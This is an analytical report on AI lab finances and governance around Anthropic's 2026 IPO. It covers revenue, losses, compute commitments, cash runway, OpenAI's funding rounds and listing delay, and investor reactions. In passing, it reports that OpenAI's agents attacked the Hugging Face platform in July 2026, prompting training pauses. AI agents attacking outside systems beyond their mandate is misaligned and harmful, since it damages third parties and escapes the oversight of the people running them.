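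On 12 November, a week before Anthropic's shares began to trade, four nonprofit groups asked a California court to block five companies from developing AI models that the groups say the companies cannot control. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the groups rely partly on warnings from the companies' own executives. A company that discloses a danger may defeat an investor's claim to have been misled, but the disclosure can help other plaintiffs show that the company knew about it.

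Investors who bought Anthropic shares in the IPO and still held them in early December had no loss to recover in a shareholder suit over the prospectus, because the share price remained well above the issue price.

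## Accounts: spending commitments and OpenAI's dispute over when to list

A lab's directors are largely free under the law to choose caution or speed, so their choice may depend on what the company can afford. Anthropic's accounts are now public, but OpenAI's are not, so much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's finances comes from press reports of a disagreement between Sam Altman and Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer.

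### Anthropic's income, losses and cash

The table covers the nine months to 30 September 2026, or the position on that date.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $33.2bn |
| Operating loss | about $1.3bn |
| Net loss | $104bn |
| Part of the net loss due to convertible notes and similar financing | about $94.3bn |
| Cash and short-term investments | $131.8bn |
| Total purchase commitments and leases | $900.9bn |
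| Part of these due by 30 September 2027 | $70.7bn |

Most of these figures appear in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), which draws on the amendment Anthropic filed on 10 November. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) rounds the cash to $132 billion. The operating loss is the sum of the third quarter's $567 million and the first-half loss of $693 million reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss*.

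The net loss is about 80 times the operating loss, mainly because of how accountants treat convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a company borrows $100 through such a note and its value then doubles, the note might be worth $200. The company may have to record the extra $100 as a loss, although it has paid nobody. Anthropic's $94.3 billion charge arose this way as investors valued the company more highly. The loss falls on existing shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company once the notes become shares. Other items outside ordinary operations account for the remaining $8 billion or so.

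The net loss is therefore a poor measure of financial pressure. Anthropic's operating loss, the amount by which the cost of running the business exceeds revenue, has shrunk quickly relative to revenue. In 2025 it was more than $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it was about 4% of revenue.

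Anthropic's operating result still varies a lot from quarter to quarter, with a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss in the third. Demand for Claude had exceeded the computing capacity Anthropic had under contract, so it bought $5 billion of capacity at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) had forecast a profit of more than $1 billion for the third quarter. Jay Goldberg, an analyst quoted by Infobae, expects Anthropic to return to profit within a quarter or two and then start losing money again.

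Anthropic earns far more from its customers than it spends on serving them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of 2026 the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run Claude for customers, or 66 cents after marketing and fees to sales partners. Most of its computing went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic loses money because it is building larger models, which it could in principle do more slowly, whereas a company that loses money on every customer needs new investors just to stay open.

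Anthropic's revenue could also fall quickly. Observer reports that 79% of it came from usage-based sales, which shrink as soon as customers use Claude less. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025, and Anthropic warned that many of its largest clients had no long-term contract. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which is still very fast, but the company's contracts are based on the assumption that sales will keep growing for years.

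### Why the totals for commitments differ

Press reports have put Anthropic's spending commitments at between about $450 billion and $901 billion, and one narrower count is lower. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, and CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which carries a Reuters report, used the confidential draft that circulated in September. Fortune's total, relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, and MarketWatch's, discussed in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, are based on the first public filing.

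| Total | Anthropic document | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $265.6bn | October filing | Fixed or minimum payments through June 2030 | IBTimes UK |
| About $450bn | September draft | Cloud contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel | Asianet Newsable |
| At least $518bn | September draft | Contracts with six partners, some of which Anthropic can cancel | CNA |
| $542bn to $567bn | October filing | $417bn of agreements plus capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031 | UA.News |
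| Up to $807bn | October filing | MarketWatch's estimate, including spending that may never happen | IBTimes UK |
| $895.4bn | Amendment of 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases | Infobae |
| $900.9bn | Amendment of 10 November | The same, eight days later | Observer |

The amounts that CNA gives for each partner add up to about $518 billion. Anthropic owed at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $31.4 billion to Microsoft and $161.2 billion on equipment leases connected with the chipmaker Broadcom. Together these come to about $414 billion, the 80% that Anthropic said it could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. The rest was up to $84.5 billion for capacity from xAI, mostly cancellable at 90 days' notice, and more than $20 billion for AMD.

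By early November several of these contracts had grown. Google's minimum had reached $121.3 billion, Microsoft's $44.9 billion and the agreement with xAI's parent, SpaceX, as much as $120.5 billion. The six-partner total also left out two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, to which Anthropic owes about $86 billion. These changes raise the total to roughly $664 billion. The remaining $230 billion or so probably includes data-centre leases and purchases that Anthropic began signing around the end of September, as it started moving towards its own data centres.

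Infobae reports that about $213.8 billion of the largest total, $895.4 billion, depended on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, or came from contracts with termination rights. The remaining $682 billion or so was firm. The $895.4 billion excludes between $125 billion and $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031. If everything goes ahead, Anthropic will spend more than $1 trillion.

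The timing of the spending matters more than the total for judging financial pressure. The Korea Times wrote that Anthropic planned to spend the $518 billion in the coming year, which would have been about four times its cash. CNA, in a Reuters report on the same draft, gives the period as a decade. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), about half of the latest total, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030, and most of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

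### How long Anthropic's money would last

The coverage ratio, a simple measure of safety from default, divides a company's cash by the payments it must make within a year. At the end of September Anthropic had $131.8 billion and owed $70.7 billion within 12 months, a ratio of about 1.9. The amendment of 2 November changed the amount owed to $69.8 billion, which leaves the ratio at about 1.9. The IPO and the private sale of Class N shares then raised $117.6 billion before costs. Adding this to September's cash gives $249.4 billion and a ratio of about 3.5.

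The ratio leaves out revenue and other costs, such as salaries. In the third quarter Anthropic took in $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace. It spent 58% of its revenue on computing and about $7.7 billion on everything else, or about $30.8 billion a year. If those other costs stay the same, Anthropic will have to pay about $101.5 billion in the year to September 2027. Even before the IPO it had enough cash to pay all of that with no revenue, so it would have run short within the year only if it had also taken on large new costs.

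The pressure comes later, between October 2027 and the end of 2030, when Anthropic must pay another $380.9 billion under its contracts, an average of about $117 billion a year. The next table shows when Anthropic's cash would run out if it borrowed nothing, cancelled nothing, signed no new contracts and spread these payments evenly.

| Revenue from October 2026 | Without the new share money | With it |
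|---|---|---|
| $68bn a year, the third-quarter pace | End of 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| $34bn a year, half that pace | April 2028 | May 2029 |
| None | December 2027 | September 2028 |

Anthropic could thus run short of money even if its revenue doesn't fall. To reach the end of 2030, it needs revenue averaging about $78 billion a year, 15% above the third-quarter pace. Without the money from the share sales, it would have needed $106 billion a year, 56% above that pace. These are rough estimates. The payments probably rise over time, which would delay the shortage but make it more sudden. Anthropic could save a great deal by ending the contracts that allow it, but its other costs will almost certainly grow, and it has kept signing new contracts.

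Tom's Hardware uses a different method and reaches a gloomier result. It estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, compared with revenue of $46 billion a year at the second quarter's pace. This comparison was out of date within weeks, because revenue grew by almost half in the following quarter, but it shows how much Anthropic's solvency depends on growth that had not happened when it signed the contracts.

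In the winter of 2026 Anthropic is far from having to release a model early to pay a bill, as the hypothetical lab did, so a shortage of cash cannot explain a decision to cut a few weeks of testing. The need for growth may still affect larger choices, such as whether to stay a year behind competitors or give up a profitable but dangerous use of Claude.

### What slower growth would cost

Some of Anthropic's financing becomes more expensive if its revenue disappoints. Under a March 2026 deal, it can pay for eligible leases by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes at 9% interest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and the notes may convert into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year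 in interest.

This arrangement resembles the loan conditions whose breach researchers have linked to more workplace injuries, although the reported penalty is a higher price, not a right for Broadcom to demand changes. Under it, Anthropic's finance staff know exactly how much missing a revenue condition would cost. If a safety delay threatened to cause such a miss, they could state the cost of the delay much more precisely than the testers could state its benefit.

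Suppliers also have reasons to keep Anthropic solvent. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for too little, Broadcom must cover part of the shortfall, up to about $43 billion. A supplier with that much to lose might lend Anthropic money in a crisis or accept later payment. It would then be in a strong position to ask for something in return, such as an earlier model release.

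Lenders have been generous so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind a set of data centres that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Much of that borrowing took place before revenue rose sharply in 2026. But investors had become more nervous by October. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that doubts about debt-funded AI spending contributed to a worldwide fall in technology shares that month. Lenders may be least willing to lend when a lab's revenue is falling and it most needs the money.

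Delaying a training run would cost Anthropic less than these contracts might suggest, because it could use at least some of the chips to serve paying customers. Its commitments for the coming year work out at about $1.4 billion a week, and it must pay most of them whether or not it trains a new model. But Anthropic told investors that it runs its computers as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and that customers want more capacity than it has. A delay may also reduce its need for the expensive short-term capacity that caused the third-quarter loss.

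The six-week training delay that Amodei announced in November may therefore have raised Anthropic's revenue in the short run. It also delays the next model, which matters more the closer competitors are. When a lab delays the release of a finished model, it has already used the computing power for training but cannot yet sell the model, so a delayed release is better evidence than a training delay that a lab will give up money for safety.

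SpaceX depends on Anthropic's growth too. Its AI business competes with Anthropic but expects to receive up to $120.5 billion from it through 2029. Anthropic can end the agreement at 90 days' notice from March 2027, so a slowdown at Anthropic could leave SpaceX with idle chips. SpaceX's shareholders may prefer that Anthropic keep training large models even when Anthropic's safety staff would rather wait.

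### OpenAI's reported figures

OpenAI's revenue figures are unaudited, and some are hard to reconcile. The most common figure is annualised revenue, usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. Friar said publicly that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. In early July 2026, Brookhart and colleagues put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion. Anthropic's actual revenue was running at $46 billion a year in the second quarter and $68 billion in the third, which would leave between $32 billion and $54 billion for OpenAI.

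A mid-August press report of more than $40 billion fits that range. At the end of September, however, Axios cited unnamed sources for a figure near $70 billion, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it. An increase of almost $30 billion in under seven weeks would be remarkable even for this industry, so the two reports may have defined revenue differently. In early December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was trailing its internal targets, which could be true despite fast growth if the targets were very high.

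OpenAI's spending is even less clear. Press reports in April mentioned $600 billion, but its draft prospectus is still confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much of that it must pay even if revenue falls short, or when. CNA notes that OpenAI expects to share the cost of Stargate, a planned $500 billion data-centre project, with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. Adding the $500 billion to the $600 billion might count the same computers twice. Without a payment schedule and a reliable cash balance, outsiders cannot calculate a coverage ratio for OpenAI like the one for Anthropic.

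### The dispute between Friar and Altman

In April 2026 The Information reported that Friar doubted whether OpenAI would be ready to list that year and was concerned about the $600 billion of spending. Altman reportedly wanted to move faster. Friar reported to Fidji Simo rather than directly to Altman. Simo ran OpenAI's applications business and has since left the company. The Information also reported that OpenAI had excluded Friar from some meetings. These claims came from unnamed sources, who may have taken sides in the dispute.

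If the account is right, it describes a serious governance weakness. A chief financial officer is usually best placed to tell a chief executive that the company cannot afford something, but one who misses the relevant meetings can do so only after others have decided. The problem would be worse after a listing, because Friar would then have to certify OpenAI's financial reports herself and could face penalties if they were false.

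The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had missed internal targets. Altman and Friar publicly denied that they disagreed. Their denial is on the record, unlike the claims it answered, but both had strong reasons to appear united while the company was preparing to sell shares. They may also have disagreed earlier in the year and settled the matter before they spoke.

OpenAI disclosed its confidential draft on 8 June but, according to AllMind, described the timing of a listing as undecided. The disclosure does not necessarily mean that Altman had won the argument. Such a draft commits a company to nothing, so a finance chief who wanted to wait could support it as easily as a chief executive who wanted to list soon.

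By 8 July Brookhart and colleagues were referring to a reported move of the IPO into 2027. In August Friar also gave staff 2027 as the year, but said the company might list sooner if growth held. In September Altman said publicly that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public, and linked the decision to safety. In November Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of the company being ready in 2027. Whatever Altman and Friar had said to each other in the spring, OpenAI ended up close to the timetable Friar had reportedly favoured.

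### Four explanations for the postponement

The order of events does not fit well with Altman's explanation that OpenAI postponed the listing for safety reasons. If that were the reason, one would expect OpenAI to have changed its plans after discovering a safety problem. But Brookhart and colleagues had mentioned the move to 2027 before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, and the training pauses came later still. The condition that Friar gave staff in August also concerned growth, though one would expect a company waiting for better safeguards to mention them.

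Safety concerns could still have strengthened the case for waiting. A company that may have to stop training its best models has good reason to delay selling shares, because it would have to disclose the problem in its prospectus or risk a lawsuit. OpenAI faced this difficulty by September. Altman's statement may therefore be an honest account of why he no longer wanted to list in 2026, even if the company first postponed the IPO for other reasons.

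The explanation that OpenAI was not ready to list accounts for more of the sequence. If OpenAI was not ready, doubts would appear early in the year, before any incident, followed by months of preparation and a target date that depended on when the work was finished. Friar's reported doubts in April, the June draft and Brockman's remark in November all fit this explanation, but almost any delay would fit it too. Companies can always find more work to do on their accounts and controls, and calling a company unready is less embarrassing than admitting that its sales have disappointed.

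Weak results in early 2026 would also explain why OpenAI changed its plan between April and July. If they were the reason, OpenAI should have become keener to list once revenue recovered, as Friar's comment about listing sooner if growth held implies. But if revenue was near $70 billion by late September, growth had more than held, and OpenAI still did not return to a 2026 date. The figure may have been too high, or it may have been too late to complete a share sale that year. A December report of more missed targets makes slow sales a more plausible reason for the continued delay.

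The fourth explanation is that OpenAI could raise money without listing. It had raised $122 billion privately in March and was looking for more by mid-September. If this explanation is right, OpenAI should have moved towards a listing when private investors became reluctant, and by December it had reduced its private round and was aiming to list in the first half of 2027. However, private money mainly explains how OpenAI could wait, not why Friar would have doubted that the company was ready.

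Poor market conditions are another possible explanation. Khaleej Times reported in October that unsettled markets had led other companies to delay their listings. This could have discouraged OpenAI from reversing its decision in the autumn, but the decision seems to have been made several months earlier. Anthropic also found plenty of buyers in November, so the market was not closed to AI labs.

The most likely account is that OpenAI postponed the IPO because it was not ready and its results had disappointed, that private funding allowed it to wait, and that the events of July to September added a safety reason. Much of this depends on the remark of 8 July, which repeats an earlier report without identifying its source. If that report was a rumour and OpenAI decided in late July or August, after discovering what its agents had done, Altman's explanation would be much more credible.

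## Share prices and funding rounds: how investors have treated governance risk

Reports of a dispute between Altman and Friar appeared months before OpenAI asked investors for more money. If investors avoid labs with unstable management, OpenAI should have struggled to find buyers in 2026, or had to accept a low price or strict conditions. The price investors pay is better evidence of their views than their comments, because they can complain about governance without risking any money. Their conditions are also evidence, since a fund that distrusts a chief executive can ask for a board seat as well as a lower price.

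### OpenAI's funding rounds

OpenAI raised $122 billion at the end of March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. In the following months, news organisations reported the spending dispute and the missed targets, senior people left the company, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In September OpenAI nevertheless asked investors for about $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. TechCentral.ie reports that it wanted to finish the round before Anthropic listed, and to have money in case its own 2027 listing was delayed.

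Investors did not accept the full price. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a first instalment of $11 billion on 6 November. Coatue Management and T. Rowe Price took part, and OpenAI had cut its target to about $20 billion after sharp swings in the value of AI companies, according to *OpenAI arrin vlerësimin marramendës prej 1.25 trilion dollarësh* (Mesazhi, citing Bloomberg). A week later, CNBC's David Faber put the amount raised at $15 billion, most of the smaller target (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). The round was still open on 2 December, when *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had extended it.

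The Paypers describes the $1.25 trillion as a pre-money valuation, which excludes the new investors' cash. Assuming the $852 billion valuation in March included that round's new money, as such figures usually do, an existing OpenAI share rose in value by about 47% between March and November. The final price was 11% below what OpenAI had asked for, but far above what investors had paid before the reports of trouble.

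OpenAI's results explain much of the investors' caution. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, gives third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of share-based pay. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. According to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported in early December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, barely higher than two months earlier and almost 20% below its fourth-quarter target. The figure of nearly $70 billion that circulated in September was therefore probably a forecast, as one of Reuters' sources said in October that OpenAI had told investors to expect $70 billion by the end of the year.

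Investors valued OpenAI highly relative to its revenue. At the third-quarter pace, OpenAI's revenue was $40 billion a year, so its $1.25 trillion valuation was about 31 times revenue. Anthropic's valuation at its issue price was about 23 times revenue on the same basis. The comparison is rough, partly because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for Claude through cloud companies as revenue, including the cloud companies' share. Even so, a price of 31 times revenue for a company that loses more than it earns shows little sign of a penalty for unstable management.

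Some of the buyers own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Coatue and Sequoia Capital joined OpenAI's round and, according to Asianet Newsable, invested $4.75 billion and $3 billion respectively in Anthropic. A fund that expects AI to be very profitable but doesn't know which lab will win may buy shares in each and tolerate some bad management.

Press accounts of the 2026 round describe a lower price, a smaller amount and a longer deadline. They mention no new board seats, no conditions about who runs the company and no safety requirements. Investors have demanded changes to OpenAI's governance before, but for their own financial benefit. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, with the right to reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by the end of the year. The restructuring removed the limit on investors' profits.

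### Resale of private shares

Employees and early investors in a private company can sometimes sell their shares to others. The company receives no money from these sales, so buyers don't need to please its managers, and the prices may reflect doubts that a funding round hides. Gestión's *Acciones de OpenAI pierden atractivo frente a las de su mayor rival* points out that existing investors may join a round to avoid upsetting the founders, then resell part of their holding.

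Ken Smythe, founder of the resale firm Next Round Capital, told Gestión's source in the spring that about six institutions had asked him to sell roughly $600 million of OpenAI shares. He approached hundreds of institutional investors and found no buyer, though he said such shares would have sold within days a year earlier. Buyers told him they had $2 billion ready to invest in Anthropic. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley offered OpenAI shares to wealthy clients without the usual charge on profits, according to a person familiar with the matter, while Goldman still charged clients who wanted Anthropic shares.

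The clearest evidence that investors declined OpenAI's shares comes from a named broker, Smythe, but he did not name the investors. He also earns money from trades, so he benefits from publicity about strong demand. The reasons given were commercial and did not concern management. Adam Crawley, a co-founder of the resale platform Augment, said that Anthropic offered a better balance of risk and return because its last valuation was $380 billion and OpenAI's was $852 billion. Some investors also worried about OpenAI's operating costs and its slower progress with corporate customers.

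| Date (2026) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | $765bn | Almost no sellers | Minfin |
| April | About $880bn | Up to $1tn | Spider's Web |
| July | $908bn | $1.2tn | Dina |

The first two rows show how unreliable resale prices are. Minfin's *Ажіотаж навколо Anthropic та тінь трильйонного мега-IPO SpaceX* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts OpenAI 10% below its March valuation. Spider's Web's *OpenAI zezłomowane. Bogacze biją się o udziały rywala* (2026), using prices from the platform Forge Global, puts it 3% above that valuation in the same month. By July, OpenAI's price was about 7% above the March round, according to Dina's *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (2026), although the reports of missed targets had come out in between. Few Anthropic holders wanted to sell, so a few eager buyers could raise its price considerably.

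Minfin also reports that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which it lost a $200 million contract, helped demand for its shares. Some investors evidently admired the company's refusal to lift its limits on military use, or thought customers would admire it. But the contract was small compared with Anthropic's revenue, so investors could approve of the refusal without giving up much profit.

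### Anthropic's valuation before and after the IPO

Investors' valuations of Anthropic fell during October and early November. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers estimated its fair value at up to $2 trillion in early October, then lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances later that month. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%, and investors began discussing valuations of $1.2 trillion or $1.3 trillion, with some considering $1.1 trillion.

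Demand then recovered. Anthropic proposed a price range of $70 to $78 a share on 10 November and sold shares at $83 eight days later. The shares first traded on Nasdaq at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17.

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. The basic value counts only existing shares, while the fully diluted value also counts shares that people may receive later, for example through employees' options or convertible notes. Anthropic has about 13.2 billion existing shares. The Paypers' fully diluted value of $1.8 trillion at the first day's close implies a fully diluted count of about 18.5 billion. The table applies both counts to each price.

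| Date (2026) | Share price | Basic value | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, issue price | $83.00 | $1.10tn | $1.54tn |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $1.47tn | $2.06tn |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.28tn | $1.80tn |
| 25 November, lowest trade | $73.85 | $0.98tn | $1.37tn |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 | $1.21tn | $1.70tn |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.41tn | $1.97tn |
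| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $1.60tn | $2.24tn |

Comparing a valuation based on fully diluted shares with one based on basic shares can make a rise look like a fall. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, valued the company at more than $2 trillion at the first trade, using the fully diluted count. Two weeks later, CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gave a value of about $1.63 trillion using the basic count, although the share price was higher.

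Investors' doubts about governance probably did not cause the fall in buyers' estimates in October. At the end of September, The Straits Times carried Reuters' account of the founders' 50.1% vote, so buyers who talked of $2 trillion in early October could already have known about it. They lowered their estimates after learning more about the company's finances and after the market fell. Governance may still have played some part, because the public filing of 26 October added details about limits on the trust's power at around the time estimates were falling.

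The share price movements after the IPO are even harder to attribute to governance. The shares rose 64% in six trading days, from the low on 25 November to the close on 3 December, although voting rights did not change. The whole market was also unusually volatile. *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% on Anthropic's first day of trading, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that major American indexes reached seven-month lows.

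Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December, and funds that copy the index must then own its shares, even if their managers dislike the founders' voting rights. JPMorgan estimates that these funds will need to buy more than $12 billion of the shares, according to *Anthropic Aktie*.

The private sale of Class N shares offers a more direct way to value a vote. Seven technology companies paid $83 a share for stock without a general vote, the same price the public paid for stock with one. If the companies had valued votes, they would probably have asked for a discount. But they do business with Anthropic and may have wanted to strengthen that relationship. They also gave up little, because an unaffiliated buyer of their shares would get the votes.

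### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news changed a company's value. The method has five steps:

1. Find out when investors first learned the news.
2. Use earlier prices, often from 120 trading days or more, to measure how the share normally moves with the market. If it tends to rise or fall by 1.5% when the market moves by 1%, its beta is 1.5.
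3. Multiply the market's return on the day of the news by beta. This is roughly the return to expect without the news.
4. Subtract the expected return from the actual one. The difference is the abnormal return.
5. Compare the abnormal return with the share's usual daily variation, and check whether other news came out at the same time.

The method needs a share price, which OpenAI does not have. After the Wall Street Journal reported on OpenAI's missed targets in late April, researchers could look only at related companies. Estrada (2026) reports in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush's Dan Ives* that Oracle, CoreWeave, Nvidia and AMD fell and that the Nasdaq 100 lost about 1.5%. If the standard deviation of the index's daily returns is 1.4%, which is typical of recent years, the index should fall by at least that much on about one day in seven. Its drop is therefore weak evidence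 that the Journal's report had any effect. The four companies' own falls, after subtracting what their betas predict, would be better evidence.

Even a large abnormal return would not have shown that investors disliked OpenAI's management. The report covered users, revenue and Friar's warning about paying for future computing contracts. Oracle and CoreWeave sell computing capacity to OpenAI, so their shareholders had good reason to worry about lower sales whoever ran OpenAI. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, called the sell-off an overreaction and recommended buying.

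Altman's dismissal in 2023 is a better test of how investors react to unstable management. OpenAI's board announced it about half an hour before the American market closed on Friday, 17 November. Shares in Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor at the time, fell 1.7% that day. They rose about 2.1% on Monday, after Microsoft said it would hire Altman. Over the two days Microsoft gained 0.3% and the S&P 500 index gained 0.9%, a difference well within Microsoft's usual variation. But OpenAI was a small part of Microsoft's value, and investors may have expected Microsoft to gain OpenAI's staff if the lab collapsed.

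Google, whose parent company Alphabet is listed, had an AI safety failure in February 2024. On 22 February it stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after users complained about historically inaccurate images. Alphabet's shares fell about 4.4% on 26 February, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 0.1%. The abnormal return was about minus 4.3%, more than twice the shares' usual daily variation. However, investors had known about the problem since the previous week, and they may have worried more that Google was falling behind in AI than that its model was unsafe.

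### The market's response to Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's announcement on 30 November that it would postpone training its next model is an example of a costly safety decision by a listed lab that researchers can study. Its shares rose 15.9% that day. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). The abnormal return was 14.4% assuming a beta of 1, and still 11.5% assuming a beta of 3. Anthropic had traded for only six days, so its true beta and the normal size of its daily movements are unknown.

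Plenty of other news could have raised the price. Other AI-related shares rose sharply, including Alphabet (7.35%) and the data storage company Seagate (more than 10%). MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* mentions that funds following MSCI's stock indexes were expected to have to buy Anthropic shares. UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut* reports that the investment bank Baird published its first recommendation on the stock that day, with a price target of $125. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes weekend rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to break encryption. The rumours may have alarmed investors, but such a discovery would also have been a sign of a very capable model.

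The timing suggests the delay explains only part of the rise. Investors knew about the delay when the market opened, and the shares opened at $96.62, about 5% above Friday's close. They rose another 10% during the day. Markets usually react quickly to simple public news, so the later rise probably had other causes, although investors may have needed time to read Amodei's long essay.

Investors probably thought the six-week delay mattered little to a company they were valuing on profits many years ahead. It is less likely that they expected the delay to cost Anthropic a great deal and that other good news outweighed the loss. The market's reaction does not show how investors would respond to a six-month delay, or to one that held back a finished model and reduced the next quarter's sales.

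### Whether founder control lowers a company's value

Research on founder-controlled companies is a better basis for estimating a governance discount than a few days of trading. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) studied American companies with two classes of shares from the mid-1990s to 2002. Companies were worth more, relative to their assets, when insiders had larger claims on profits, and worth less when insiders had more votes. Insiders with many votes and few shares can make decisions that benefit themselves while other shareholders bear most of the cost.

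Companies that choose such a share structure may differ from others in ways that affect their value. To account for this, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick used characteristics that help predict a company's share structure but should not directly affect its later value, such as whether its name included a person's name. The resulting estimates were similar but less statistically certain.

Later work suggests the effect depends on a company's age. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that companies with two share classes tended to have higher valuations at listing than similar companies with one, but that this advantage faded over the following years. Investors may welcome a founder's vision at first and later worry that nobody can remove a founder whose judgement has declined.

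Anthropic's founders have about 61% of the general vote but only roughly an eighth of the stock, and *Extreme Governance* associates this kind of gap with lower value. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus warned that decisions made under this structure "may negatively impact the value of our Class A common stock". But the studies covered founders who might use control for their own benefit, so they do not show how investors value founders who might use it to give up profit for safety.

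A moderate discount would also be impossible to see in Anthropic's price. If investors had taken 5% off for governance, the issue price without that discount would have been about $87, roughly $4 higher. The shares lost more than $14 in their first half hour of trading. Professional estimates differ by even more. Constantin cites the research firm New Constructs, which said Anthropic might be worth only $144 billion, while Arete Research set a target of $300 a share, or about $4 trillion on the basic share count. There is also no similar company to compare it with. DT Next's *Corporate experiment* notes that Anthropic would be about 30 times as valuable as the next largest listed public benefit corporation, the software maker Veeva Systems.

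### What investors and their advisers said

Fund managers preparing for Anthropic's IPO seem to have asked little about its governance. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at the company, told DT Next that many investment managers had called him in recent months about its business strategy but asked few questions about its trust or legal form. He expected Anthropic to choose safety over money in some cases, which he thought might put off some investors. Paul Abrahimzadeh, of the investment firm 1789 Capital, thought buyers would be enthusiastic despite the unusual structure. He said investors "have to own it" and that the question was the price.

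Pension funds have been more critical, though their main concern is shareholder rights. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents public, union and corporate pension funds, has long opposed giving founders more votes than their financial stakes justify. In 2026 it wrote a letter about Elon Musk's voting control of SpaceX. Its executive director, Glenn Davis, said it would "wait and see" how Anthropic's structure worked, but added that the founders were ultimately accountable to themselves. SpaceX's shares still rose 19% on their first day of trading, slightly more than Anthropic's.

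A shareholder group may object to founder control without asking for more safety. If pension funds could outvote Anthropic's founders, they might demand faster releases or stronger oversight of dangerous models. The council does not say in its statements which the funds would prefer.

*Anthropic*, a PitchBook analyst note from 9 June (Rolfes, 2026), gave Anthropic 8.0 out of 10 for what PitchBook calls governance optionality. PitchBook sells data and research on private markets, and the score was its opinion before the prospectus was public. Rolfes allowed for a range of 5.5 to 8.5, depending partly on whether the founders would have voting control, which they now do. The category covers matters such as shareholders' rights and the simplicity of the corporate structure, but does not measure whether a board could stop a dangerous release.

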